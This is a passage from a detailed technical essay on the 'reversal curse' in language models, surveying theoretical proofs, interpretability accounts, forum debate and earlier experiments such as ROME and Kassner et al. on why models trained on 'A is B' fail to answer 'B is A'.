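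The effect on the reverse direction is nonetheless easy to write down. For a small step that raises the probability of B given A, the change in the reverse log-probability is approximately

$$
\Delta \log P(A \mid B) \approx \eta \, \nabla \log P(B \mid A) \cdot \nabla \log P(A \mid B)
$$

η is the step size, and each ∇ is a list with one number per weight, showing how much the log-probability would rise if that weight rose slightly. The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. If the weight changes that help the model predict B from A also help it predict A from B, the sum is positive and the reverse probability rises without any training on the reverse direction. If the two predictions depend on different weights, the sum is close to zero and the reverse probability barely changes. The objective doesn't determine which case applies. That depends on how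 the network computes its predictions. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics* analyses this mathematically for two simplified models.

If the sum is zero, the model incurs the full loss of 6.9 nats on the first of the 50 reversed sentences, and the next training step raises only the probability of that name after that description. The same happens with each of the others. By the end, the model can produce 50 names from their descriptions, because it has trained on them in that order, but it has learned nothing about the other 950. Repeated passes through the data make a general habit of reversal even less likely to develop. The smallest GPT-3 went through the fine-tuning data ten times, and after the first pass or two, memorizing the reversed sentences would already have achieved most of the reduction in loss that such a habit could provide.

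Berglund and colleagues say this doesn't show that the model had to fail. In a footnote, they allow for a "meta-learning" explanation, in which the model stores the information about A and B symmetrically. A network trained on billions of sentences might have come to store each fact as a single record that can be read in either direction. Training on a forward sentence would then improve both directions, even though the update is myopic. The loss doesn't measure how well the weights will respond to the next update, so this way of storing facts would have to arise as a by-product, perhaps because one shared record takes up less room than two. The myopia of training therefore explains why the failure was possible, but showing that it was likely requires a further claim about the network.

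### Why a perfect fit leaves the reverse open

More training on the forward sentences can't determine whether the model will succeed in reverse either. The model in the example above had fitted its 1,000 sentences perfectly, and the table shows that its loss on them would be 6,908 nats, the lowest possible, whether it always gave the right name after a description or almost never did. None of the sentences begins with a description, so the training text doesn't constrain how the model continues one.

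Bayes's rule turns P(B | A) into P(A | B), but this does not give the probability measured by the reversal test. Each name begins one sentence in a thousand, each description always follows its own name, and no description belongs to two names, so the rule gives the right name a probability of 1. That is the probability that a sentence began with the name, given that it *ended* with the description. The reversal test measures the probability that the name comes next when a sentence *begins* with the description. "Uriah Hawthorne composed Abyssal Melodies" and "Abyssal Melodies was composed by Uriah Hawthorne" are different strings, and no law of probability connects how often people write each one. They are connected because the same fact makes both sentences true, and because of writers' habits.

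Even to answer the question that Bayes's rule does cover, a left-to-right model would have to go through the candidate names and check how well each one predicts the description. Gemini 2.5 Flash did roughly this when it reasoned through invented celebrities, but a model that answers immediately cannot.

### Dennett's stances

The two forecasts treat the objective differently, and Dennett's *Intentional Systems* (1971) provides useful vocabulary for the difference. It describes three ways to predict a chess computer's moves. From the *physical stance*, one traces the electrical events inside the machine. This would work in principle but is hopeless in practice, and people mostly use it for breakdowns, as when they predict that nothing will happen because the machine isn't plugged in. From the *design stance*, one assumes that the machine and its parts will do what they are for. For example,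 we can predict that a typewriter bell will ring near the margin without knowing what the bell is made of. From the *intentional stance*, one credits the machine with goals and information and works out the most rational move. Dennett thought this was a person's best hope against the strongest chess programs of his day, which had become too complicated for even their designers to predict from the program.

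The design stance is harder to apply to a language model than to a chess program because engineers wrote the model's objective and training procedure, but not its weights. Dennett notes that one can take the design stance at several levels, depending on which parts one treats as the smallest working units. For a language model, these levels lead to different expectations. The model as a whole is a device for predicting text, so if it works, it will predict reversed sentences better than chance. But the update rule is a device for lowering the loss on the current batch, and it can do that flawlessly without changing the model's predictions for reversed sentences.

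The forecast of success also relies on a stronger stance than the design stance. Dennett's intentional stance adds the assumption that the design is optimal, and rationality here means only optimal design for a goal. The argument from co-occurrence doesn't involve beliefs, but it assumes that the goal is low loss on human text and that the model does whatever would serve that goal. Dennett warns that such predictions fail where the design has a weakness, just as design-stance predictions fail where the machine is broken. A model with a low overall loss can still have a weakness that rarely raises that loss.

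### Executing adaptations

Biologists face a similar choice when they use natural selection to predict how animals behave. In *The Psychological Foundations of Culture*, the evolutionary psychologists Tooby and Cosmides (1992) hold that organisms are "best thought of as adaptation-executers rather than as fitness-maximizers". An adaptation-executer follows routines that past selection produced, whereas a fitness-maximizer would work out in each new situation what leads to the most surviving offspring. In a passage quoted in LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors*, they explain that selection cannot "see" an individual in a particular situation and tailor its behaviour to it.

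The wiki's example is taste. Human taste suits a past in which calories were scarce, and it still works the same way where food is cheap. People whose diet has too many calories and too few micronutrients don't start to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers unpleasant, as they would if taste buds served reproduction directly. In the ancestral environment, both descriptions of taste would have led to much the same forecast, but their forecasts differ when conditions change.

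On this reading, the objective is a record of what training reinforced, and a prompt that begins with a description is a change of conditions. No update on a forward sentence could depend on how the model would respond to that prompt. Someone who predicts failure treats the model as an adaptation-executer, while someone who predicts success assumes it will achieve low loss by any available means, including means that no update favoured. The comparison with natural selection is loose, because selection works through the births and deaths of many organisms and gradient descent adjusts one set of weights directly. But both processes respond only to what happens while they are running.

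The reversal curse is some evidence for the adaptation-executer reading. But this reading alone would have been little help in predicting the curse, because we would first have had to find out which routine training reinforced. We can predict what people will like to eat because we know fairly well what taste buds respond to. Updates on "A is B" could have reinforced a routine that amounts to "after A, produce B", but they could equally have reinforced "A and B belong together", which would also produce B after A. The loss on forward sentences would be the same for both routines, and a model that executed the second would pass the reversal test. Anyone who used this reading to predict failure would have needed a reason to expect the one-way routine.

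### A model that knows the fact

Most people who use a chatbot unthinkingly treat it as something that knows facts and answers questions. This is the intentional stance, and *The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition* defends it as the best available tool for explaining how language models behave. According to Dennett, crediting a system with beliefs is useless unless we suppose that it also believes what follows from them, since otherwise we could never rule out that it will do something "utterly stupid". Anyone who believes that Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of Abyssal Melodies also believes that the composer of Abyssal Melodies is Uriah Hawthorne. On this view, a model that knows the fact should answer the reversed question.

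That forecast failed. Dennett writes that when such forecasts fail, people first revise what they took the system to know or want, and question its rationality only later. For the reversal curse, one can revise the model's knowledge. Dennett imagines a man who owns the Encyclopaedia Britannica but knows no English. In a sense the man possesses the information in it, but not in a sense that would help anyone predict what he does, and perhaps a model possesses the reversed fact in the same way. One can also revise the model's goals. Berglund and colleagues point out that training teaches models to predict what people would write, whether or not it is true, so a model might have inferred "B is A" and still not "tell us" when prompted.

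If these revisions are unconvincing, we can give up part of the assumption that the model is rational. Dennett considers a creature that follows a rule of logic on some subjects but not others, and suggests replacing the rule with a separate one for each subject. A model that reverses facts in its prompt but not facts in its weights is much like this creature. Dennett adds that the intentional stance becomes increasingly cumbersome as such exceptions accumulate, until we drop the assumption of rationality and predict from the design stance. Each of these repairs makes the failure understandable afterwards, but none would have suggested beforehand that a model would answer nearly every question in one direction and almost none in the other.

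A second version of the forecast assumes that language models have no knowledge of their own and instead simulate the people who might have written a text. Readers debated this idea in 2023 in the comments on *LLMs trained on “A is B” fail to learn “B is A”*, a forum post in which Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) reprinted the introduction of their paper. One commenter took the result as evidence against the view that models are "just simulating people in a given context". If they were, the commenter argued, the model would know that A is B and would be simulating a person clever enough to answer a very easy question, especially as the data contained other facts in both orders. The commenter conceded that this might be a straw man, since few people may hold the view in such a simple form.

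Another commenter used the same view to explain the failure. If 20,000 people say that A is B and nobody says that B is A, you might conclude that one isn't supposed to say it, and a model that simulated people would then refuse to say it too. So the idea of simulation, like the training objective, was compatible with either result. Refusal fits the details badly, though. A third of the facts in Experiment 1 appeared in both orders, which hardly suggests a taboo on reversal. A model that avoided the right name should also have given it a much lower probability than other names, but there was no significant difference in any of the twelve runs.

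A reader in the same thread would have "confidently predicted the opposite result for the largest models". This reader thought that language models compress their training text into abstractions. The fact about Tom Cruise's mother would then be an abstract link between two names, which the model could put into words in many ways. Someone replied that the largest models should need to compress less than small ones, since they have more room. That reply might have led one to predict that small models would reverse facts better than large ones, but Experiment 1 showed no such trend, and models of every size failed.

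### Sentences that do not reverse

Several commenters objected that a good predictor shouldn't reverse "A is B" sentences. "The apple is red" doesn't imply "red is the apple", and "Ben is swimming" doesn't imply "swimming is Ben". One commenter looked through ten of his own tweets that used "A is B" and found a different meaning of "is" in each, most of which can't be reversed. If most sentences of this form don't reverse, a model that doesn't reverse them would have generalized correctly from its training text.

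The objection is correct about English but weak against the experiment, because Berglund and colleagues used descriptions that were each meant to fit one person, such as "the composer of Abyssal Melodies", and facts of that kind do reverse. The models also reversed them easily when the sentence was in the prompt, so they could identify this as a reversible use of "is". The commenter who gave the apple example replied that people probably rely on thousands of narrower patterns, such as a person's name followed by a creator's title and a work, and that a model would need a good deal of information about composers and chancellors to do the same. The models' success with facts in the prompt suggests that they had enough.

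Berglund and colleagues replied more generally in the thread that even if the model couldn't tell whether a sentence reverses, it should have formed a loose association. Someone who reads that A is the mother of B has good reason to expect A to turn up in later sentences about B, because B is related to A and probably knows her. The objection therefore predicts that the right name will become somewhat more probable after its description, though not probable enough to be the model's answer. The comparison of log-probabilities was designed to detect such an increase, but it showed none.

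The result excludes a loose association of any practical use, but not a very faint one. Averaged over the twelve runs, the right name came out about 0.5 nats below a random one. The reported averages and p-values imply that, in eleven of the runs, chance alone would typically shift the difference by between 0.5 and 0.8 nats. If training had made the right name ten times as probable, the difference would have been 2.3 nats, about three times the largest of those chance shifts. A hundredfold increase, the best response in the example where only one description in ten leads to the expected name, would have produced a difference of 4.6 nats, which would have been impossible to overlook. A doubling would have produced a difference of only 0.7 nats, which a single run could easily have missed.

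One commenter argued that the absence of "B is A" from the training text should also count as evidence. A reader who has seen "A is B" many times and never the reverse has some reason to think that people don't say the reverse. That is a good reason to expect few sentences that begin with B, but the prompt in the reversal test already begins with B. The model only has to predict which name follows, and the absence of "B is A" is no reason to predict a random name over the right one. The same commenter admitted that, if asked beforehand, they would probably have guessed that language models could make these reversals.

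A more serious objection is that reversed questions hardly ever come up. One commenter wrote that few people are interested in Mary Lee Pfeiffer for her own sake, so hardly anyone asks who her son is, and a model loses almost nothing by being unable to answer. A two-way record might also be harder to build into a network, and it would be right for only some relations. Suppose the 1,050 sentences in the invented example have twenty tokens each, with an average loss of three nats per token. The total loss is then 63,000 nats, and the 311 nats that reversal would save are about half of one per cent. A network with limited capacity might lower its loss more by learning something else. One of the paper's authors granted in reply that two-way links may not be worth building, but said that this would still be interesting.

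Rarity can't be the whole explanation, because reversal was common in the fine-tuning data of Experiments 1 and 3, and the models still failed on the remaining items. It may still explain why the original training, on ordinary text, had never taught the models to store facts both ways in general. But that depends on how many resources a two-way record requires, which nobody in the thread had measured. If it required few, even a saving of half a per cent would have been worthwhile, and the same reasoning would have led one to expect the models to succeed.

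## What must be added to the objective before the failure follows?

To derive the failure from the objective, we must also assume that the network relies on mostly different weights to produce B after A and to produce A after B. Several accounts published since September 2023 try to explain why the weights would be separate, and models in a few experiments have still learned the reverse under certain conditions.

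### One-way entries in a lookup table

On 24 September 2023, Neel Nanda, who researches the internal workings of language models, replied to the paper in a Twitter thread. He suggested that a transformer, the type of network behind nearly all large language models, stores "A is B" as a lookup-table entry that leads only from A to B. The two main parts of each transformer layer are attention heads, which copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, and an MLP, a block of artificial neurons that works on each token position separately.

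Nanda's example is Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer. He imagined the following steps:

1. In an early layer, an attention head copies information about the token "Tom" to the position of the next token, "Cruise".
2. At that position, a neuron in an MLP responds when the current token is "Cruise" and the previous one was "Tom".
3. The neuron's output makes "Mary" more likely as the next word of the answer, and marks "Lee" and "Pfeiffer" as the words to follow it.
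4. Attention heads in late layers move "Lee" and "Pfeiffer" to the positions where the model needs them.

Nothing in this circuit responds to "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" as an input. To answer the reverse question, the model would need another neuron that responds to her name and makes "Tom" more likely. Sentences that start with Tom Cruise's name and end with his mother's don't train such a neuron.

This account explains why learning carries over to a new wording but not to a new order, which the missing loss term could not explain. A neuron that responds to "Tom Cruise" will respond in almost any sentence about him, but not in a question that mentions only his mother. The account also fits the models' success with facts in the prompt, where attention heads can find the name and copy it without using the table.

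In their sketch of the myopic update, Berglund and colleagues also suggest that the one-way link might form when training on "A is B" slightly alters the model's internal representation of A, perhaps in the MLPs of the middle layers, so that it contains information about B. A blog post by jbetker (2023), *Is the Reversal Curse a generalization problem?*, likewise treats the curse as a limit of look-up rather than of reasoning.

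Nanda offered his circuit as an intuition and did not measure it in a model. He also wrote that he couldn't see a reasonable way for a network to implement the symmetry, a stronger claim that now looks wrong, at least for small networks.

### Why the reverse weight need not move

Hanlin Zhu, Baihe Huang and colleagues turned the idea of separate weights into mathematics in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics* (2024). In their simplest model, each text has only two tokens. Each token has a fixed vector (a list of numbers), and a square matrix of weights, Θ, determines the score of token y after token x:

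$$
\text{score}(y \mid x) = x^\top \Theta\, y
$$

A higher score means a higher probability. Suppose each token's vector has a 1 in its own position and zeros elsewhere. The score of token j after token i is then the matrix entry Θᵢⱼ, and the score of i after j is Θⱼᵢ. Training on "i, then j" raises Θᵢⱼ and lowers the other entries in row i. It leaves row j, which contains Θⱼᵢ, unchanged.

For other vectors, we can use the dot product from the previous section, which tells us how much a step on the forward direction changes the reverse. In this model it works out as

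$$
\nabla \log P(B \mid A) \cdot \nabla \log P(A \mid B) = (A \cdot B)\,\big[(B - \bar{B}) \cdot (A - \bar{A})\big]
$$

B̄ is the average of the vectors that the model expects after A, and Ā is the average of those it expects after B. The first factor, A · B, measures how much the two tokens' vectors overlap. Zhu and Huang's team draw the vectors at random in a space with so many dimensions that they hardly overlap. The product is close to zero, so the forward step barely affects the reverse direction.

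Their theorem shows that this remains true throughout training. Let L be the training loss and L_rev the loss on one fact that the model has seen in only one order. At every time t, with high probability,

$$
\frac{L_{\text{rev}}(t)}{L_{\text{rev}}(0)} \geq \left(\frac{L(t)}{L(0)}\right)^{\varepsilon}
$$

where ε can be as small as we like if the vectors have enough dimensions. With ε = 0.01, for example, the training loss could fall to a thousandth of its starting value while the reverse loss stayed above 93% of its own. The training data include both orders for every other pair, so the model sees reversal demonstrated and still does not apply it to the remaining fact.

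For 100 pairs, a vocabulary of 200 tokens and ε = 0.01, the guarantee formally requires vectors with more than 10²⁷ dimensions. In simulations, Zhu and colleagues found that the number of dimensions needed grows only with the logarithm of the vocabulary size.

They also study a one-layer transformer trained on three-token sentences, each made of an entity, a relation and another entity. They prove that as training continues, the probability of the right answer approaches 1 in the forward direction but never exceeds 1/M in the reverse direction, which is the chance of guessing correctly at random from a vocabulary of M tokens.

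The proof assumes that the model is trained with the usual next-token loss, that nothing in training ties the weight from A to B to the weight from B to A, and that all the weights start at zero. A loss that treated both orders alike might avoid the curse, but Zhu and colleagues warn that it could also teach a model to turn "John is tall" into "tall is John".

The strongest assumption is that training can adjust the weight between each pair of tokens separately. In a real transformer, such a weight is the combined effect of token vectors and matrices that many facts share, so a change to A's vector affects both what the model predicts after A and how readily it predicts A. The proof also assumes that the relation token doesn't attend to itself, so the model's answer depends only on the first entity, and the model can't distinguish "mother of" from "son of". The failure then follows almost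 immediately, because if B has never appeared as the first entity, its row of weights is still zero, however many other facts the model has seen in both orders.

To see whether deeper networks behave in the same way, Zhu and colleagues trained a 24-layer transformer from scratch on 140 pairs in both orders and 60 in only one. Averaged over ten runs, it learned its training sentences almost perfectly but did no better than uniform guessing on the 60 reversed sentences left out of training. The network's plotted "weights" are also near zero in the untrained direction, but a "weight" here is the score the network gives one entity when shown only the other. The plot therefore confirms that the network fails in reverse, but does not show that it stores the two directions separately.

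### Filling in the reverse block

Ma and colleagues showed that a different choice of training sentences can change the outcome, even with the same next-token loss and no reversed facts. Their theory also concerns a one-layer transformer. Its attention is fixed, and the weights that lead from input entities to output entities form a single matrix, which is the product of two smaller trained matrices. For one pair of entities, the matrix has four entries:

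$$
W = \begin{pmatrix} A \to A & B \to A \\ A \to B & B \to B \end{pmatrix}
$$

With many pairs, each entry becomes a block. Forward facts require large weights in the lower-left block, while reversing them requires large weights in the upper-right block. Ma and colleagues prove that training on forward facts alone leaves the upper-right block at zero. The model therefore gives every candidate for A the same score when given B and the reverse relation.

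The proof starts from a known tendency of gradient descent. When the trained matrix is a product of two others, and many matrices could fit the data, training tends towards one with a small nuclear norm. The nuclear norm is the sum of a matrix's singular values, which measure the strength of the separate patterns that make up the matrix, so training tends to produce a matrix made from few patterns.

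For a simplified calculation with one pair, suppose the forward fact requires the weight from A to B to be 1, and let g be the reverse weight, from B to A. If the other two weights are zero, the nuclear norm is 1 + |g|, which is smallest when g is zero. Ma and colleagues then add "identity bridge" sentences, which link each entity to itself, as in "The name of Alice is Alice". These require the weights from A to A and from B to B to be at least 1.

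| Training data | Matrix | Nuclear norm if g = 0 | Nuclear norm if g = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward fact only | (0, g; 1, 0) | 1 | 2 |
| Forward fact and identity sentences | (1, g; 1, 1) | 2.24 | 2 |

With the identity sentences included, filling in the reverse weight gives a simpler matrix than leaving it at zero. A matrix of four ones contains a single pattern, which we could describe as "A and B belong together", while three ones and a zero require two. The matrix of four ones is a small working version of the shared, two-way record that training might in principle have produced as a by-product.

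For the full model, Ma and colleagues prove that identity sentences give the right name a higher score than any other. The theorem assumes that a unique best matrix exists and that the vector for the reverse relation is exactly the negative of the vector for the forward one, so the model starts with "wife" encoded as the inverse of "husband". They justify the second assumption as an idealisation of what a model learns in its original training. The result also depends on the matrix being factorised. If training could adjust each entry separately, as in Zhu and colleagues' transformer, the same identity sentences would not make the right name any more likely than the wrong ones.

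### How far the gain goes

The pretrained model that Ma and colleagues brought from near zero to about 50% in reverse was Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. They fine-tuned it on 100 invented marriages and tested it with questions like "The wife of Bob is?". The simple identity sentences from the theory did not help. The experiment worked only after they rewrote the data as three kinds of question and answer:

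- "The name of Alice's husband is?", with the answer "Bob", repeated six times
- "The wife of Alice's husband is?", with the answer "Alice"
- "The name of Bob is?", with the answer "Bob"

This recipe produced the improvement, and a set of parent-child facts gave a similar result. Guessing among the hundred wives would be right only about 1% of the time, so the model had learned many of the links. But its success varied greatly with the details.

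| Variation on the marriage task | Accuracy in reverse |
|---|---|
| Simple identity sentences | about 0% |
| Rewritten sentences, names of one token (numbers such as "34") | nearly 100% |
| Rewritten sentences, names of two tokens | about 50% |
| Rewritten sentences, names of three tokens | about 10% |
| Weight decay of 0.15 | 12% |
| Weight decay of 0.30 | 55% |
| Weight decay of 0.45 | 33% |

Weight decay shrinks all the weights slightly at each training step. It also pushes a factorised matrix towards a small nuclear norm, so there is a theoretical reason to expect it to help, though too much evidently does harm. The model also learned to copy the name in the question, and within a few steps it answered almost every question about Bob's wife with "Bob". The share of such answers fell to about 10% over the first 200 steps and then slowly rose again.

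The added sentences nearly state the answer. "The wife of Alice's husband is?" makes Alice a prediction target right after a question about a wife, and "Alice's husband" refers to Bob. The model can copy the answer from the question, but training still links "wife" and this description of Bob to "Alice". Ma and colleagues prove that, in the one-layer model, their task is equivalent to forward generalization. The model learns that "Alice's husband" and "Bob" have the same name and that the wife of "Alice's husband" is Alice, then extends the second fact to Bob. It never has to read a lookup-table entry backwards, so the experiment doesn't refute one-way storage.

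The names in Experiment 1 were already prediction targets at the start of their sentences, so being a prediction target somewhere is not enough, but it may be necessary. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) trained models to restore hidden words and found that many could then answer in reverse. When they never hid A, accuracy in reverse fell to 0% on all three data sets where they tried this. In one version of that test, the model still had to write A but could copy it from earlier in the text, much as Llama could copy "Alice", and this didn't help. In Ma and colleagues' data, the word "wife", which connects the copied name to the reverse question, may make the difference.

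Even so, the loss in their experiment contains no term for "Alice" after "The wife of Bob is?", and the probability of that answer rose substantially. The absence of a term for A given B therefore does not imply that a model cannot learn A given B. The experiment leaves open a narrower claim, that the failure follows from the objective together with ordinary forward data. To test that claim, we need a model that learns to reverse facts without any helpful extra sentences about them.

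### Names and the things they name

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, trained standard transformers with a standard prediction loss but no written names. They gave each entity (a person or thing) and each relation its own single learnable vector. They trained the models on both directions of each fact about one set of entities and only one direction of each fact about another set, then tested them on the missing directions.

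Wang and Sun measured success by mean reciprocal rank, which gives 1 point if the right answer is ranked first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third, and so on, then averages the points. Models with between 1 and 18 layers scored from 0.81 to 0.98. These figures are somewhat inflated because Wang and Sun report the best test score from each long training run. But with thousands of entities, scores this high are far above chance, and the loss never included the missing direction of any tested fact. This is a more direct counterexample than the identity bridge because the data contained only the forward statements of the tested facts.

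Wang and Sun's experiment also shows how much Zhu and colleagues' proof depends on its assumptions. The proof assumes that the weights for different facts are independent, but they were not independent in the one-layer transformers, which were among the models that succeeded. It is harder to explain why Zhu and colleagues' 24-layer network failed, since it also represented each entity by one token. That network was trained on only 140 two-way pairs and one relation with its inverse, whereas Wang and Sun used at least 2,500 two-way entities, six relations with their inverses and three million training steps. A model may need many more examples than Zhu and colleagues used to learn reversal as a general rule, but neither study isolates the cause.

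Wang and Sun assigned each entity a written name of two tokens, like a first name and a surname, and ten entities shared each token. With these names, ordinary next-token training gave 0.0% accuracy in reverse at every depth they tried.

The models failed whether or not they used the same vector for a token as input and as output. This counts against an explanation in *Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers* (2025) that B receives no update while the model learns "A is B", because B's tokens are not yet in the context. With shared vectors, predicting B does update B's vector.

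Wang and Sun attribute the reversal curse to a binding problem in transformers. In cognitive science, the binding problem is the question of how a brain combines scattered information into a single concept. A person who reads about the host of the 2024 Olympics and about the centre of the French Revolution connects both to Paris. In a transformer, the lower layers recognise an entity the model reads, while the upper layers form a representation of an entity it is about to name. If the model doesn't treat the two as the same entity, which Wang and Sun call inconsistency, a fact learned about one doesn't carry over to the other.

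They also describe a problem of entanglement, in which learning about one entity disturbs what the model has learned about another. Let a and b be the internal vectors for two entities, and let α and β be the patterns of neuron activity that produce them. After a training step of size η, the vector a changes by

$$
\Delta a = -\eta\,\lVert\alpha\rVert^2\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial a} - \eta\,(\alpha \cdot \beta)\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial b}
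$$

The first term is the change that would reduce the loss for a. The second is interference from b, and it disappears only if the two activity patterns don't overlap. People with similar names will tend to have overlapping patterns, even though you can't infer facts about one from facts about the other.

To test the first idea, Wang and Sun changed the model so that it predicted an entity's internal vector instead of the words of its name. The layers that read names also produced the vectors to predict, so an entity had the same representation as input and as prediction target. Reversal now worked, with a mean reciprocal rank of 0.86 in the shallowest model. The score fell to 0.23 in the deepest model, which fits their view that entanglement builds up from layer to layer. Scores fell further when more entities shared each name token.

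A memory layer that kept the entities apart improved the scores considerably. Ordinary layers with almost the same number of parameters did much worse, so capacity does not explain the difference. But the memory layer did not help a model that still predicted words. Wang and Sun therefore regard inconsistency as the main obstacle.

The modified model also has a different training loss, so its success can't show that binding was the only thing that mattered. Wang and Sun also had to specify where in the text each entity's representation was. They present their account as a conjecture and say that their solution is tailored to this task. Ma and colleagues' results on name length give the conjecture some support, since their Llama model reversed facts about one-token names almost perfectly and mostly failed with three-token names.

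### Evidence from larger models

The proofs by Zhu and colleagues and by Ma and colleagues hold only for networks with at most one layer, and Wang and Sun trained small transformers on artificial facts. The 50% result comes from a pretrained language model, but it measures the model's answers, not how it stores facts. None of this work shows where the largest GPT-3 stored the fact about Uriah Hawthorne.

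Coda-Forno and colleagues trained two pretrained models, BERT-Large (340 million parameters) and Gemma-3 (four billion), to answer in reverse. They then compared the activity in the MLPs just before a model completed a fact with the activity just before it completed the reversed fact. The two patterns were far apart. A simple classifier also found no consistent step from a fact to its reverse that didn't lead equally well to some other stored fact. The researchers conclude that the models had probably stored each fact as two entries instead of one shared record.

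This fits Nanda's account, but the models were about to name different entities in the two cases, so we would expect some difference in activity even if they drew on a shared record. The classifier could also detect only linear relations. Finally, these models had learned to reverse, unlike those in the original puzzle.

Earlier research on how models recall facts bears more directly on larger models. Berglund and colleagues cite experiments by Meng and colleagues, who edited a model's weights to change a fact and found that the change did not carry over to the reverse direction. They also cite Geva and colleagues, who concluded that transformers store facts in their MLPs as directed key-value pairs, where the key is a pattern the model recognises and the value is what it then adds to the prediction. Berglund and colleagues call this evidence circumstantial, but Geva's group published the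 first of these analyses in 2021, so the storage premise had some support that did not come from the reversal curse.

Directed storage alone would not have been enough to predict the failure, because training on one sentence could store an entry in each direction. The myopic update explains why it would normally store only one. A forecaster who combined the objective with one-way storage, and assumed that no other training data would link the two directions, would have had good reason to predict the failure.

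## Did anyone expect the result before it was published?

There seems to be no dated forecast of the reversal curse, meaning a prediction of how an experiment would come out, made before anyone had run it. Researchers did record several observations of models failing to reverse a fact before or alongside the September 2023 paper, and one earlier result pointed the opposite way.

### One edit for each direction

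The earliest observation comes from research on editing facts inside a model, *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). Meng, Bau and colleagues first looked for where GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters, recalls a fact. They gave it prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", added random noise to the landmark's name so that the model partly lost the answer, and then restored its internal activity one point at a time. Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the model's answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the activity at the last token of the name, in layer 15, recovered 8.7 points. The middle layers' MLPs contributed far more to this recovery than attention did.

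They then tried to change facts with a method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which rewrites a single weight matrix W in one of these MLPs. Let k\* be the pattern of activity that appears when the model reads "Space Needle", and let v\* be an output that makes the model say "Paris". The edited matrix is

$$
\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top, \qquad \text{with } \hat{W}k_* = v_*
$$

where C summarises the patterns that occur in ordinary text, and the vector Λ has the size needed to turn the old output into the new one. For any other pattern k, the output changes by

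$$
\hat{W}k - Wk = \Lambda\,(k_*^\top C^{-1} k)
$$

The number in brackets is close to zero unless k resembles the Space Needle's pattern. A question that names only the city doesn't contain that pattern, so the edit barely affects the answer.

The version of the paper dated 13 January 2023 describes edited associations as "directional" and points out that a sentence with the Space Needle at the start and one with it at the end need separate edits. The limitations section of an earlier version does not mention direction, but that version does report results for paraphrases. Across 7,500 edits, the new fact became more probable than the old one for 99.9% of the edited statements and 88.6% of paraphrases. So the paper had described edited facts that usually carried over to new wordings but not to the reverse direction eight months before the reversal curse was named.

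However, this remark was about an editing tool that uses the subject's name as its key by design. The tool would have produced one-way edits even in a model that had learned both directions from ordinary text, as long as the model looked them up separately. To predict the reversal curse from the remark, a reader would have had to assume that training on a sentence works like a ROME edit. Somebody may have done so. In the comments on the forum post by Berglund and colleagues, one person wrote that they had been wondering about the phenomenon ever since the ROME paper mentioned it, but they didn't say which result they had expected.

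### A model that reversed too much

Kassner, Krojer and Schütze (2020), in *Are Pretrained Language Models Symbolic Reasoners Over Knowledge?*, studied reversal three years before the September 2023 paper and found nearly the opposite. They trained BERT, a model that learns by filling in hidden words, from scratch on invented facts, each linking two entities by a relation. Some relations were symmetric, like "married". Others had an inverse, so "John loves soccer" was paired with "soccer thrills John". The training data included most of these facts in both orders and the rest in only one.

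The model therefore had to supply the missing half from its weights alone. It did this very well at first.

| Test on facts left out of training | Correct |
|---|---|
| Reversing a symmetric relation | 98.40% |
| Reversing a relation with its inverse | 87.21% |
| Recognising that a relation is not symmetric | 14.85% |
| Reversing a relation with its inverse, after training that included evidence against symmetry | 17% |

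The last two rows come from follow-up experiments, which showed that BERT had learned to reverse relations indiscriminately. When Kassner and colleagues queried facts with randomly chosen relations in reverse, BERT named the original subject in close to 100% of cases. They then added relations in which the same entity appeared as the subject of some facts and the object of others, but no fact appeared with its reverse. BERT still treated most of these relations as symmetric.

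Kassner and colleagues concluded that neural language models easily learn that the order of two entities doesn't matter, but have difficulty learning that this is true of only some relations. They allowed that much larger training sets might change this result. They also guessed that people have the opposite bias, since nearly all English verbs are asymmetric and people probably assume that a relation doesn't reverse unless they have evidence that it does. Anyone who relied on this paper in the summer of 2023 would have worried that models would reverse too many facts.

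The finding does not contradict the reversal curse, because BERT's training can hide either entity and have the model predict it from the other. But the paper discussed BERT and GPT-2 together as pretrained language models and drew its conclusion about neural language models in general. Only a reader who already suspected that the training objective made the difference could have limited the finding to BERT.

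In the same paper, Kassner and colleagues also anticipated a weakness of the later experiment with celebrities and their parents. They tested BERT and a similar model, RoBERTa, on real relations. For "shares borders with", 152 answers were consistent in both directions and two were not. For comparisons of planet size, only nine were consistent and 36 were not. They attributed the good scores mostly to memorized phrases, after a Google search returned 54,800 hits for "jakarta is the capital of indonesia" and 1,290 for "indonesia's capital is jakarta". Without control over the training text, they could not tell inference from memory, which is why they had turned to invented facts.

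### Found while looking for something else

The remaining sightings all date from a few weeks in 2023. In August, Roger Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic published *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023). An influence function estimates how much one extra training text would change a model's output. In its classical form, the influence of a text z on the answer A after the prompt B is

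$$
\nabla \log P(A \mid B)^\top\, H^{-1}\, \nabla \log P(z)
$$

where the matrix H describes the curvature of the training loss. Without H, this is the dot product that measures how far a training step on one direction shifts the other. Grosse and colleagues estimated a version of it in large models, using several approximations.

Grosse and colleagues wrote artificial training sentences and varied the order of the parts. One prompt was about the first President of the Republic of Astrobia, an invented country, and the answer was Zorald Pfaff. Sentences that put the name before the office had consistently less influence than sentences in the order of the prompt. Their remaining influence didn't change when the words "first President of the Republic of Astrobia" were deleted, so it apparently all came from the name, which would make Zorald Pfaff a slightly more likely answer to any question.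 Grosse and colleagues concluded that the model had not transferred the relation between the name and the office. They found a similar effect in translation between English and Mandarin, where flipping the order of the two languages greatly reduced a text's influence on a model with 52 billion parameters.

Berglund and colleagues posted their paper on 21 September. A few days later, Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li published an instalment of their series on the "physics of language models". According to Berglund and colleagues, Allen-Zhu and Li found a complete failure in reverse in models trained from scratch on synthetic data with varied wordings, and signs of the same failure in existing GPT models.

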